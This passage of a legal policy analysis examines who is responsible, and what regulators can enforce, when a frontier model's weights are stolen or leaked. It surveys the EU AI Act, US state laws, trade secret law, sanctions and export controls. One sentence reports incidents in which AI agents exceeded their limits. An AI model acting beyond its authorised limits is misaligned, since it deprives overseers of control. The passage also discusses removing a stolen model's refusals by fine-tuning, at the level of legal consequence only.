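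New York may require developers to report on copies they don't control. The Assembly's version of the amending bill, on the New York State Senate website, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, without specifying who must deploy or operate them. If the chat company offered Model M to New Yorkers, the Act could therefore apply to the model, and the Californian company could have a duty to report.

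Governor Hochul's signing memo also suggests that she expected such reports. The memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its own knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified. Hochul may have been thinking of open-weight models, but the wording also fits a stolen one.

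### Copies outside the developer's control

If the Californian company already sells access to Model M in Europe, it is the model's provider and remains so after a theft. Under the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, an unaltered copy is not a new model with its own provider.

The original developer could argue that it is not responsible for a stolen copy because it never consented to the copying. This is a better argument than lack of control, but the guidelines do not address consent. Lack of control can't be enough by itself, since a developer that publishes open weights remains the model's provider even though it can't control the copies. The guidelines' footnote on control over the weights doesn't help the developer much either, because it only concerns who modified a model.

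The original developer can perform most of its duties with its own copy of the model. Under the Code, it would have to review its safety framework if the theft had made its safeguards materially less effective, and update its report to the AI Office if its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable no longer held. It could not install filters on the chat company's servers, and nothing in the Code suggests that it must.

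The Californian company's responsibility is weaker for an altered copy. The guidelines count later development as part of a model's lifecycle when the provider does the work or has someone do it on its behalf. If the chat company removes Model M's refusals, it is not acting for the Californian company. The Californian company could still be at fault for its original safeguards, because the Code requires them to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning.

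The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But recalling Model M would close the Californian company's official service and leave the stolen copy running, perhaps with more customers than before.

Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures, so a company that did everything it could should not be fined for failing to retrieve every copy. A recall order against the chat company would be more useful, if the chat company is a provider and the Commission can enforce the order.

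### The product-liability defence

The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law. The Californian company could therefore be Model M's provider under the AI Act and still owe nothing to someone the stolen copy injures.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The manufacturer of a defective component, such as the model inside a chat service, can also be liable. Under Article 11, however, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service.

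This defence fits theft well. The 1985 directive had a similar defence for producers that had not put a product "into circulation". In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice explained that the older defence mainly covers cases where someone other than the producer has caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. A company that never released Model M should be able to rely on the new defence. However, it would have to prove the facts, and it may not know how the copy got out.

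If the company already sold Model M as a hosted service, an injured person could argue that the model was on the market. The company's best answer is that the relevant product is the copy that caused the damage, which it never supplied. This answer is weaker if the copy was leaked rather than stolen, because the company may have supplied the leaked copy to a customer. In that case, the company could try to prove that the defect probably arose after it supplied the copy, for example because someone removed the model's refusals. The directive restricts this defence when the defect results from software or modifications within the manufacturer's control, but a developer does not normally control changes to a leaked copy.

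The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Someone who lost only money to one of the fraud group's scams could not claim under it, even against the group itself.

### Whether the victim should pay

The practical argument for holding the developer responsible is that it is easy to find and has money to pay damages, while the thief may be impossible to find. The developer is also best placed to prevent the theft, but much of the harm from resulting scams or attacks may fall on strangers. A company that considers only its own losses, such as the loss of a trade secret, will therefore tend to spend too little on security.

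But liability improves security only where better precautions would have prevented the theft. If RAND is right about the best-resourced states, the Californian company could follow every measure in the Code and still lose Model M to the intelligence agency. Making the company pay for whatever the agency did next would punish it without making the model safer. It would also give the company a strong reason to hide the theft when the authorities most need early warning.

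The current rules mostly judge the developer on its own conduct. New York's amending bill, for example, gives injured people no right to sue under the Act, and preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This is sensible because a company controls its security and its reports, but not what a stranger does with the copy. It is harder to defend California and New York requiring a company to report a theft only after it has led to an injury. Prompt reporting takes a careful company little effort, and waiting for an injury makes the warning too late for the first person hurt.

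## Can AI rules be enforced against someone outside the jurisdiction?

Regulators have little power over someone who runs a stolen model from abroad and has no money, staff or customers in their territory. They can often apply their rules to that person, and sometimes impose a fine, but they can rarely collect it or force the person to delete the model. If the person does rely on local businesses, such as app stores or business customers, regulators have much more power over those businesses.

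### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three powers. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make a rule that covers certain conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to decide a case against a particular person. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make that person comply, for example by seizing money or closing premises.

International law gives states much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad. But a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The EU can therefore write rules for a company in Shenzhen, but its officials can't search the company's offices without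 China's permission.

The AI Act fully uses the first power, since Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers wherever they are established.

The second power is also fairly easy to use, because the European Commission can decide a case against a model's provider without going to court. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Nothing in the regulation suggests that a provider can stop the case by staying silent. However, the Commission needs to know whom to write to, so it can't use this power against an anonymous uploader.

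The third power largely stops at the EU's borders. Under the EU treaties, national courts in every member state enforce the Commission's fines, so the Commission can collect from a bank account in Frankfurt. Courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another country's public penalties. Most US states, for example, have adopted a uniform law on recognising foreign judgments that expressly excludes fines. The Commission could therefore collect little more from the chat company than the assets it keeps in the EU.

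### The Commission's tools, from a representative to a fine

The Commission can use the tools in this part of the Act only against a model's provider. On the narrow reading of "provider", none of them applies to the chat company. A court might, however, adopt the purposive reading.

The Act deals with providers outside the EU mainly through authorised representatives. Such a provider must appoint one in writing before it places a model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. Slaughter and May notes that the role involves more than receiving correspondence.

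The arrangement works only if the provider chooses to appoint a representative, and a thief has good reasons not to. A representative that suspects the provider of breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why, as *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* explains. The chat company would have to find somebody in Europe willing to vouch for a model whose training the company can't describe. Even if it did, the Commission could contact the representative but not fine it, because fines under this part of the Act apply to providers. The requirement could still help the AI Office notice the chat company, since a missing representative is much easier to spot than a stolen model.

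*Article 91*, in the European Commission's official online text, also lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. A request is useful only if the Commission knows who the provider is and the provider would rather answer than be fined.

The Commission first used this power in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published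 a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission has not named the companies, so it isn't known whether any Chinese company answered. But the requests show that the Commission is willing to write to providers far outside the EU. The chat company would struggle to answer a similar letter, because it couldn't truthfully describe the training data, and a false answer can itself lead to a fine.

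If a provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, but it needs the provider's cooperation to do so. *Article 92* allows the Office to request access, which under the implementing regulation can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can see. The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do.

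With a stolen model, however, the Commission may not need to ask, because its staff could download the uploader's file or subscribe to the chat company's service and see whether the model helps with dangerous requests. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If the Californian company agreed to help, comparing the service with the company's own copy could also show that the service was running Model M.

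The most drastic step is to take a model off the market. On 11 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents. No recall is known to have followed.

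The Commission's power is less direct than Regnier's description suggests. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may "request providers to" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the implementing regulation, in urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings and order a provider to keep a model off the market. Neither provision lets the Commission order a broadband company to block a website, and neither would retrieve a file that people had already downloaded.

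A provider that ignores any of these requests risks a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. If the chat company had a turnover of €20 million, it could owe three quarters of a year's revenue, although the fine has to be proportionate. No such fine is publicly known so far.

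The Commission can collect a fine only if the company has assets in the EU or wants to keep trading there. Time limits are less of an obstacle. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it is continuing, and investigative steps can extend this to ten. It then has another five years to collect, but each attempt restarts that period, and the implementing regulation sets no overall limit. An unpaid fine could therefore remain collectable for a long time, making it risky for the chat company to open a European bank account.

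An operator with no assets or business to lose in Europe can ignore an EU fine, and therefore also the requests that the fine is meant to enforce. The European Commission describes its approach to model providers as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate", which suits companies that want a good relationship with their regulator.

### Blocking a service under the system rules

The rules on AI systems give authorities a stronger tool. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce these rules for most systems. The AI Office supervises some too, including those whose provider also supplies the underlying model.

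The AI Act applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, to AI systems. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work, that regulation lets an authority demand the removal of content from a website. If the website's owner refuses, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*.

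The authority supervising the chat company could therefore have its service blocked, whoever counts as the provider of Model M. On the purposive reading, the company provides both the model and the system, and the AI Office would supervise it. On the narrow reading, it provides only the system, and a national authority would supervise it.

The serious-risk condition limits when a service can be blocked. Readily explaining how to make a chemical weapon would probably meet it, but failing to tell users that they are talking to a machine probably would not. Users can also easily get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. But a company that sells subscriptions would still lose ordinary customers, because many of them will switch to a competitor rather than use a VPN.

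### What a state attorney general can do

In California, only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report doesn't face them. The main penalties in New York's amended RAISE Act also apply to large frontier developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fraud group, the uploader and the chat company have no duties under either law, so the state frontier laws fail at the first kind of jurisdiction regardless of where they are located.

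Distance does matter if a foreign AI company that is already a large frontier developer steals Model M, because the Attorney General would have to sue the company, and a court can hear the case only if it has personal jurisdiction over the company. Under US Supreme Court decisions, including *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), the company must have deliberately directed some activity at the state, and the claim must arise from or relate to that activity.

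Selling subscriptions to Californians would almost certainly be enough. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California let a Californian sue a Canadian company in the state over data it had taken from his phone, even though the company treated users elsewhere the same way. A rival that used Model M only in its own offices in Asia would be harder to sue. Breaking into a Californian server is an act directed at California and would support a claim about the theft, but the Attorney General's claim would be about the rival's failure to publish a report.

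If the rival didn't appear, the court could rule against it by default, and California could collect from its American bank accounts or from American customers who owed it money. A court in the rival's own country would probably refuse to help collect the penalty, just as US courts refuse to collect European fines. SB 53 provides for penalties but gives California no power to block the rival's service, even if a penalty goes unpaid.

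Texas has a more realistic claim against the chat company because its AI law covers deployers, but the company would have to break one of the law's fairly narrow prohibitions. The state's attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking a penalty. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

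### The uncollected fines on Clearview AI

No regulator is known to have tried any of this against someone with a stolen model. The closest test of European fines on a foreign company is the case of Clearview AI, a New York company that collected billions of photographs from the internet and built a face-recognition search engine for police. European data-protection law, like the AI Act, covers some companies that have no office in Europe.

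| Regulator | Date announced | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | One tribunal overturned the fine in 2023. In October 2025 a higher one ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No known payment. The regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order |
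| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The four original EU fines total €90.5 million. Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it had no place of business or customers in the EU. The regulator then said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, which would matter if they ever travelled to Europe or owned anything there.

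Clearview did change its business after a lawsuit at home, because an Illinois court could have enforced a judgment against it. In May 2022 it settled the Illinois case by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States.

Like the chat company, Clearview is a named business outside Europe. But its similarity to the fraud group matters more, because it can affect Europeans without needing anything from them. Regulators had no European service to block or revenue to seize. A chat service for Europeans would be more exposed to enforcement.

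### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had users in Italy, how it handled their personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though people who had already installed it could reportedly keep using it.

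DeepSeek was later more willing to deal with Italian officials. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate investigation after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers may be false. A company that wants customers in a large market has a reason to negotiate with regulators there, even if it first disputes their jurisdiction.

The DeepSeek case is the closest precedent for the chat company, which also has a brand, an app and European users. But DeepSeek could resolve the competition authority's complaint by changing its warnings. The chat company can't produce the Californian company's training records or consent, so it has less to offer a regulator. It also has less reputation to protect and might prefer to reopen under another name.

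The case is also relevant to the uploader. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so someone in Italy with suitable hardware could still run one at home after the order. The authority had acted against the company's service but had no practical way to restrict the weights.

### Indicted hackers

American prosecutions of foreign hackers bear more on the theft of a model than on its deployment. In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers for breaking into the networks of companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. None of them is known to have appeared in an American court.

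Suspects who travel are easier to catch. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain trade secrets from GE Aviation, when he went to Belgium in April 2018. Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in November 2022. China got him back in a prisoner exchange two years later. In 2016, Czech police in Prague arrested Yevgeniy Nikulin, a Russian who had hacked LinkedIn and Dropbox, and an American court later sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

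Prosecutors can therefore sometimes reach a thief whom a regulator can't, but the crime must be serious enough for extradition. Failing to publish a summary of training data isn't, and the AI Act gives nobody the power to arrest the chat company's director at an airport.

### Customers, hosts, app stores and payment firms

Despite the Clearview fines, a rule that covers people abroad can be useful even when its main target ignores it, because it lets authorities act against local businesses that help the target break the law.

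Regulators can most easily act against a foreign provider's local customers. In February 2021, Sweden's data-protection regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for unlawfully using Clearview's service. The AI Act also puts duties on EU businesses that use or import foreign systems. From December 2027, a company that imports a high-risk system will have to check that the foreign provider has assessed the system and appointed a representative. A national authority can fine an importer that skips these checks without contacting anybody abroad.

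App stores and hosting companies have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner used the act to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek failed to comply with her request to withdraw the app or meet European rules on data transfers. The recipient has to assess such a notice, although it isn't an order, and a host that knowingly leaves illegal content in place can lose its protection from liability.

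The definitions of "provider" and "deployer" therefore matter somewhat in practice, even for people who will never pay a fine. The Digital Services Act relies on other laws to decide what is illegal. If the chat company is breaking the AI Act, an authority can report its app on that ground. If the uploader has no duties under the AI Act, the file doesn't break it, and anyone who wants a host to remove the file needs another law, such as trade secret law.

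App stores can respond quickly when the law penalizes them directly, as they did in the United States with TikTok. A 2024 statute set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosts that kept supporting the app under Chinese ownership. Apple and Google removed it from their American stores in January 2025, as soon as the ban took effect. They restored it the following month, after the new administration promised not to enforce the law. Congress wrote that statute with TikTok in mind, and no comparable one exists for stolen models.

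A business that charges its users is also vulnerable through the firms that process its payments. The AI Act gives authorities no power over these firms, although card networks' rules generally forbid payments for illegal services. A US law of October 2006 banned payment processing for unlawful internet gambling, and PartyGaming, a betting company in Gibraltar, stopped taking real-money bets from Americans that same month. American regulators could not easily reach PartyGaming, but they could reach the banks that handled its customers' payments.

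A court may be able to reach infrastructure even when the people using it live in other countries. In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed that a court in Virginia had let it seize a website used by a group that resold stolen access to its AI services. The group members Microsoft later named lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Seizing the website disrupted the service because the group had stolen access to the models (LLMjacking), not the weights. A group with its own copy of the weights could have moved to another site.

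Each of these measures also depends on someone finding out that a service is running a stolen model. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. The Californian company is the most likely to complain. A hosting company may struggle to verify a complaint, since an altered copy of Model M under a new name can look like many other models.

### How this applies to the five holders

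The recruitment firm is the easiest of the five to enforce the rules against. It has an address in the EU, so a national authority can use its ordinary powers to demand documents, order the firm to withdraw its tool and fine it. Its customers are probably nearby too. The hard part is discovering that the tool contains Model M, which the firm itself may not know.

The chat company is abroad, but Europeans have to be able to find its website, install its app and pay for it. Each of those steps involves a business in Europe that authorities can pressure. The company might never pay a fine, but the fine would still make its European partners nervous. It could start again under another name, but it would lose customers each time and might eventually decide that Europe was not worth the trouble.

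Authorities can often get the first copy removed, because public libraries of models will often take down a file after a well-founded complaint. Once people have shared the file directly with each other, no company can withdraw it, and authorities can do very little about those copies. They could not fine the anonymous uploader even if the Act applied to that person.

The fraud group sells nothing to the public, so there is no app or subscription to block. If it rents chips from a cloud company, that company can close its account, as long as someone notices what the group is doing. If it owns its chips, the AI Act adds almost nothing to what the police could already try under fraud law, because the Act's duty to disclose deepfakes will do little to deter people who are prepared to risk prison for fraud.

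Only the intelligence agency's own government could make it stop using Model M, and that government may well have ordered the theft. The AI Act excludes the agency's work, the American frontier laws don't cover it, and foreign courts generally grant states immunity for official acts such as espionage.

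## Which other laws apply, and what changes have been proposed?

Trade secret law covers more of the people who might run a stolen model than any AI law does, because it applies to someone who uses a secret knowing that another person stole it. However, it mainly protects the original developer's business. The developer can choose not to sue, and the protection may end once the weights are public. Criminal law, sanctions and export controls fill some of the gaps, but none requires an unauthorised operator to test a model or report its risks.

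### Hacking laws and the later user

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone who breaks into the Californian company's network and copies Model M commits that crime. Running the copy is not a further offence under the same provision, because the holder is authorised to use their own machines. The chat company would be guilty only if it had taken part in the break-in, for example by hiring the hacker.

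Leaks are harder to prosecute as hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who was allowed to search a licence-plate database did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching it in exchange for a bribe. An employee whose job includes access to a model's weights may therefore be able to copy them without violating the Act, although other laws would still apply.

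Some European countries go further than the United States. The French criminal code sets a prison term of up to five years for fraudulently extracting, holding, copying or passing on data from a computer system. Germany's offence of handling stolen data covers people who acquire it or pass it on to enrich themselves or harm somebody. The offence is limited to data that is not generally accessible, so it would probably stop applying once the uploader's file had spread.

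### Trade secrets, before and after an upload

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because it is not generally known and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of an unreleased model should qualify easily. A developer with very poor security could lose this protection, so developers have a reason to guard their weights even where no AI law requires it.

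Both laws cover people who had no part in the theft. Using a secret is unlawful if the user knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who had obtained it improperly. The fraud group and the chat company would struggle to deny this, since the Californian company has never offered Model M to anyone. The recruitment firm has a better defence if the uploader presented the file as an ordinary open-weight release. But that defence depends on what the firm knows or should know each time it uses the model, so a letter from the Californian company could end it. An EU court may then let an innocent user pay compensation instead of ordering it to stop.

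Public posting weakens all of these claims. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop a man republishing a program that decrypted DVDs, because the secret had probably spread too widely to protect. The court added that an obscure or brief posting might not destroy a secret. If Model M stayed online for only an hour, the secret might survive. If thousands of people had copied it, the uploader would still owe damages for destroying the secret, but someone who downloaded the file months later might owe nothing. Trade secret claims could therefore fail against the recruitment firm, the holder a court could most easily reach.

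The American act can apply to foreign companies. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed Motorola to claim damages for worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's stolen code, because Hytera had promoted the products at American trade shows. A chat company that advertised to Americans would be in a similar position, although collecting the damages abroad would be as hard as collecting a fine.

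A more basic weakness is that the developer decides whether to sue, though the danger to the public would be the same either way. Mistral did not sue over the Miqu upload, and another company might license its model to the thief or keep the theft quiet to protect its share price.

### Economic espionage and the Linwei Ding case

American prosecutors can act without the developer's agreement. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, or to receive, buy or possess one knowing it was stolen. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years, or 15 if the offender meant to benefit a foreign government. If the offender did not, prosecutors must also prove that he or she meant to benefit someone economically and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. The director of the chat company fits that description, but an uploader who acted out of mischief might not.

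In the best-known AI prosecution under this act, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. The files would have helped somebody build the machines that train models, but they did not include model weights. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover weights too. Ding was living in California, which made him much easier to prosecute than the fraud group would be.

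### Whether anyone owns copyright in the weights

No court seems to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights. Copyright protects human expression, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated calculation sets the billions of weights. A developer could argue that the engineers' choices shape the result, though those choices seem more technical than creative. EU law similarly requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. The developer has a stronger copyright claim to the program that runs the model, if the thief copied that too.

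Copyright in the material used to train a model may also matter. In a case against OpenAI in November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that a model which had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. On that view, a songwriter could object to the uploader's file even if the Californian company had no copyright of its own. An English court took a different view of an image model in the same month.

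Whether copyright protects model weights matters in practice because hosting companies have a quick procedure for copyright complaints, which Meta used after the LLaMA leak. A host that doubted the weights were protected could refuse to remove them, but few hosts would want to go to court over an anonymous user's file.

### Sanctions on people who profit from a theft

A US executive order of April 2015, since amended, allows the Treasury to freeze the American assets of people involved in serious hacking. It expressly covers those who use trade secrets abroad for commercial gain, knowing they were stolen by hacking, if the theft significantly threatens national security or the economy. A law that took effect in January 2023 also provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets, by hacking or other means.

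The government has used these powers in a similar case. In February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools an executive had stolen from an American defence contractor. Like weights, the tools were secret software that a buyer could copy and resell.

Sanctions could hurt the chat company more than a fine, because Americans are not allowed to do business with a sanctioned company. Apple, Google, the largest card networks and the largest cloud companies are all American, so the chat company would lose most of its ways of reaching and charging customers, including European ones. But the government has to identify its target first, and the threat has to be serious, so sanctions would do little to an anonymous uploader. A foreign intelligence agency that expects to be sanctioned might not change its behaviour.

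### The export control on weights, and its removal

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced an export control specifically for model weights. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains, it covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Exporters would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default for most countries.

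The control would still have applied after the weights left the United States. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a company in China that trained its own model on chips subject to US controls. It would have needed an American licence to transfer that model to another company in China. The chat company could not lawfully have passed on Model M either.

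The new control applied to transfers, not use, but a general prohibition in the export regulations bars people from knowingly using an illegally exported item. As written, the two rules together came close to a worldwide ban on knowingly running a stolen frontier model. The exception for published weights was a possible loophole, because if a thief's upload counted as publication, it could have removed the licence requirement for everyone else.

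The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the wider package of rules, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced the package, and formally repealed it from 19 November 2026. The repeal included the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Some general export controls remain, including those on items for foreign military-intelligence users, so sending Model M to the intelligence agency could still be illegal.

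The Commerce Department had meanwhile used export law against a developer. On 12 June 2026 it notified Anthropic by letter that two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, would be subject to export controls (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). The letter is unpublished, but Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that it required a licence before any foreign person could access the models and relied partly on the military-intelligence controls. Both sides have publicly confirmed the restrictions. Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the department had lifted them and a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about approving Fable 5.

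Anthropic responded to the letter by shutting off both models for everyone, which it could do because it ran them on servers it controlled. A similar letter to the chat company would work only if the company were willing to obey.

In one respect, export law fits theft better than it fits the Anthropic case, because a thief who copies the weights to a server abroad has sent them across the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a hosted model's weights never leave the United States, so it is debatable whether a foreign customer's access is an export.

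### The advisory on distillation

The closest thing to an official US response to model theft concerns distillation, a different practice in which one model is trained on another's outputs. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published an advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests to American models to help train their own. They assessed that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

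According to the advisory, the companies broke the developers' terms of use, shared premium subscriptions between teams and hid where their requests came from by sending them through resellers, known as "transfer stations". The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on every entry in the list, though it does not disprove the wider accusation.

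A thief who takes a model's weights gets the whole model immediately, whereas a distiller gets only the model's answers, and the new model trained on them may lack some of the original's abilities.

The agencies advise American companies to counter distillation by detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing intelligence with each other. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. None of these measures works against someone running a stolen copy on their own machines. The advisory also creates no new offence or penalty.

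Congress has concentrated on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese buyers from purchasing the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The ban could make it harder for a Chinese company to run Model M for many customers, but it would not change the company's legal status.

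### Regulating whoever controls the weights

Legislators could define a regulated person as anyone who controls a frontier model's weights, whether or not that person trained the model. No legislature is known to have proposed this for stolen models. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, but the changes that Lau and colleagues describe concern incident reports, audits and state laws, not who counts as a developer.

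This definition could cover every holder of Model M except the intelligence agency, which a legislature would probably exempt or be unable to bind. In practice, it would most affect the recruitment firm and, through its business partners, the chat company. It would have to be limited to people who hold the weights without the developer's consent to avoid covering users of open-weight models. The duties could be limited to things such a person can do, such as stopping the service, deleting the file and naming the source.

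### An offence of knowingly running stolen weights

A specific criminal offence is also only a theoretical option. It would overlap with the Economic Espionage Act and the French offence of holding stolen data, but it could cover people without a commercial motive and could apply after the weights had become public, when trade secret law may not.

The offence could apply to the fraud group and the chat company, and to the uploader if the offence also covered passing the weights on. The recruitment firm would commit it only if it continued after learning the truth. Of the five, the chat company's managers would probably have the most to fear because they can be identified and may want to travel, whereas members of the fraud group already risk prison.

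The main difficulty is that once copies circulate under new names, it is hard to prove that a deployer knew the model was stolen or leaked. A broad offence could also deter researchers from examining a leaked model to find out how dangerous it is, so legislators would need to exempt them.

### Identity checks on people who rent chips

In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out AI chips should have to verify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers and report large training runs, but it is not known to have finalised these requirements.

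The November 2026 rule is a narrower check. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with parent companies, in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it.

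The threshold is also much too high to cover someone running one stolen model. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so it would take about 760 of them to reach the threshold. If Model M has 5 × 10^11 parameters and each takes two bytes, the weights occupy about 1,000 gigabytes. They would fit on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and only a service with many customers would need hundreds.

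General identity checks could expose the fraud group or the chat company if either rented its chips. They would not affect the uploader, who needs no chips to share a file, or an intelligence agency with its own data centre. A cloud company may know a customer's name but not which model the customer is running. To find out, it would have to inspect private files or get a tip from the original developer.

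### Mandatory security before a theft

Better security is the only proposal that could affect all five holders, because it might stop them from getting Model M. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access, and the AI Act already requires this for models with systemic risk on the EU market. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security that companies could adopt, the highest meant to withstand the most capable state hackers.

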